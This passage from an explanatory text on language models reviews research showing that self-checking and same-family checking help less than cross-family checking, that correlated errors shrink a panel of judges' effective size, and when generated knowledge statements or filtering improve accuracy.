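Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with outside checking across 37 models and nine tests. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checks by another model in the same family, and most from checks by a model in a different family. Checking helped less when the two models' solutions were more alike. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong solutions when those came from themselves or from another model in their family.

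Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Two models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), shared errors are most common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A panel of checkers therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. If $n$ checkers' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

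$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reported a milder result with ten other models, whose unanimous agreement was worth about 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. This is consistent with the finding that other families make better checkers, because an outside model can be more independent than the model that wrote the statement and still share many of its false beliefs. Running a program, using a calculator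 or looking up a source adds information that neither model had.

### When to generate fewer statements, or none

Filtering can't rescue a list that the model didn't need. As the earlier formula for the change in accuracy implies, statements that correct a share $r$ of wrong answers and spoil a share $l$ of right ones help a model with accuracy $A$ only if

$$\frac{r}{l} > \frac{A}{1 - A}.$$

A model that is right half the time benefits whenever $r$ exceeds $l$. At 90% accuracy, $r$ must be more than nine times $l$, and at 95%, more than nineteen times.

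Filtering can make generated statements useful to more accurate models. Suppose the statements correct some share of a model's wrong answers and spoil an equal share of its right ones. Without a filter, they help only if the model is right less than 50% of the time. A filter that prevents 80% of the spoiled answers and 10% of the corrections raises the ratio of corrected to spoiled shares from 1 to 4.5, so the statements help any model that is right less than 82% of the time. A model more accurate than that should answer without them.

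The experiments roughly fit this pattern. *Rainier* reports no gain on three sets of science questions that its answering model had already trained on. With Llama-3-70B, the entropy and similarity filter described earlier scored only half a point higher than answering directly.

Weak models can also do better without generated statements if the statements are poor enough. When Sun and colleagues reran self-talk on CommonsenseQA with four sizes of GPT-2, every size scored lower with the clarifications than without them. The largest fell from 32.3% to 31.4% and the smallest from 29.0% to 24.8%. These models got most questions wrong without clarifications, but the clarifications corrected too few of those answers to raise the scores.

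When some generated statements would help, writing fewer is often easier than filtering more strictly. If the two useful statements are among the first 20 and the model stops there, one third of the statements that pass the ordinary filter are useful. If it writes 180 more, it has to either keep more useless statements or lose useful ones to a stricter filter. A model can also write less by leaving out facts it is unsure of, but it may then leave out the fact it needs. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the higher hallucination rate, also answered 58% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, 10 percentage points more than Argon. The difference may come from greater knowledge as well as less caution, so the two rates alone don't show how many right answers Argon withheld.
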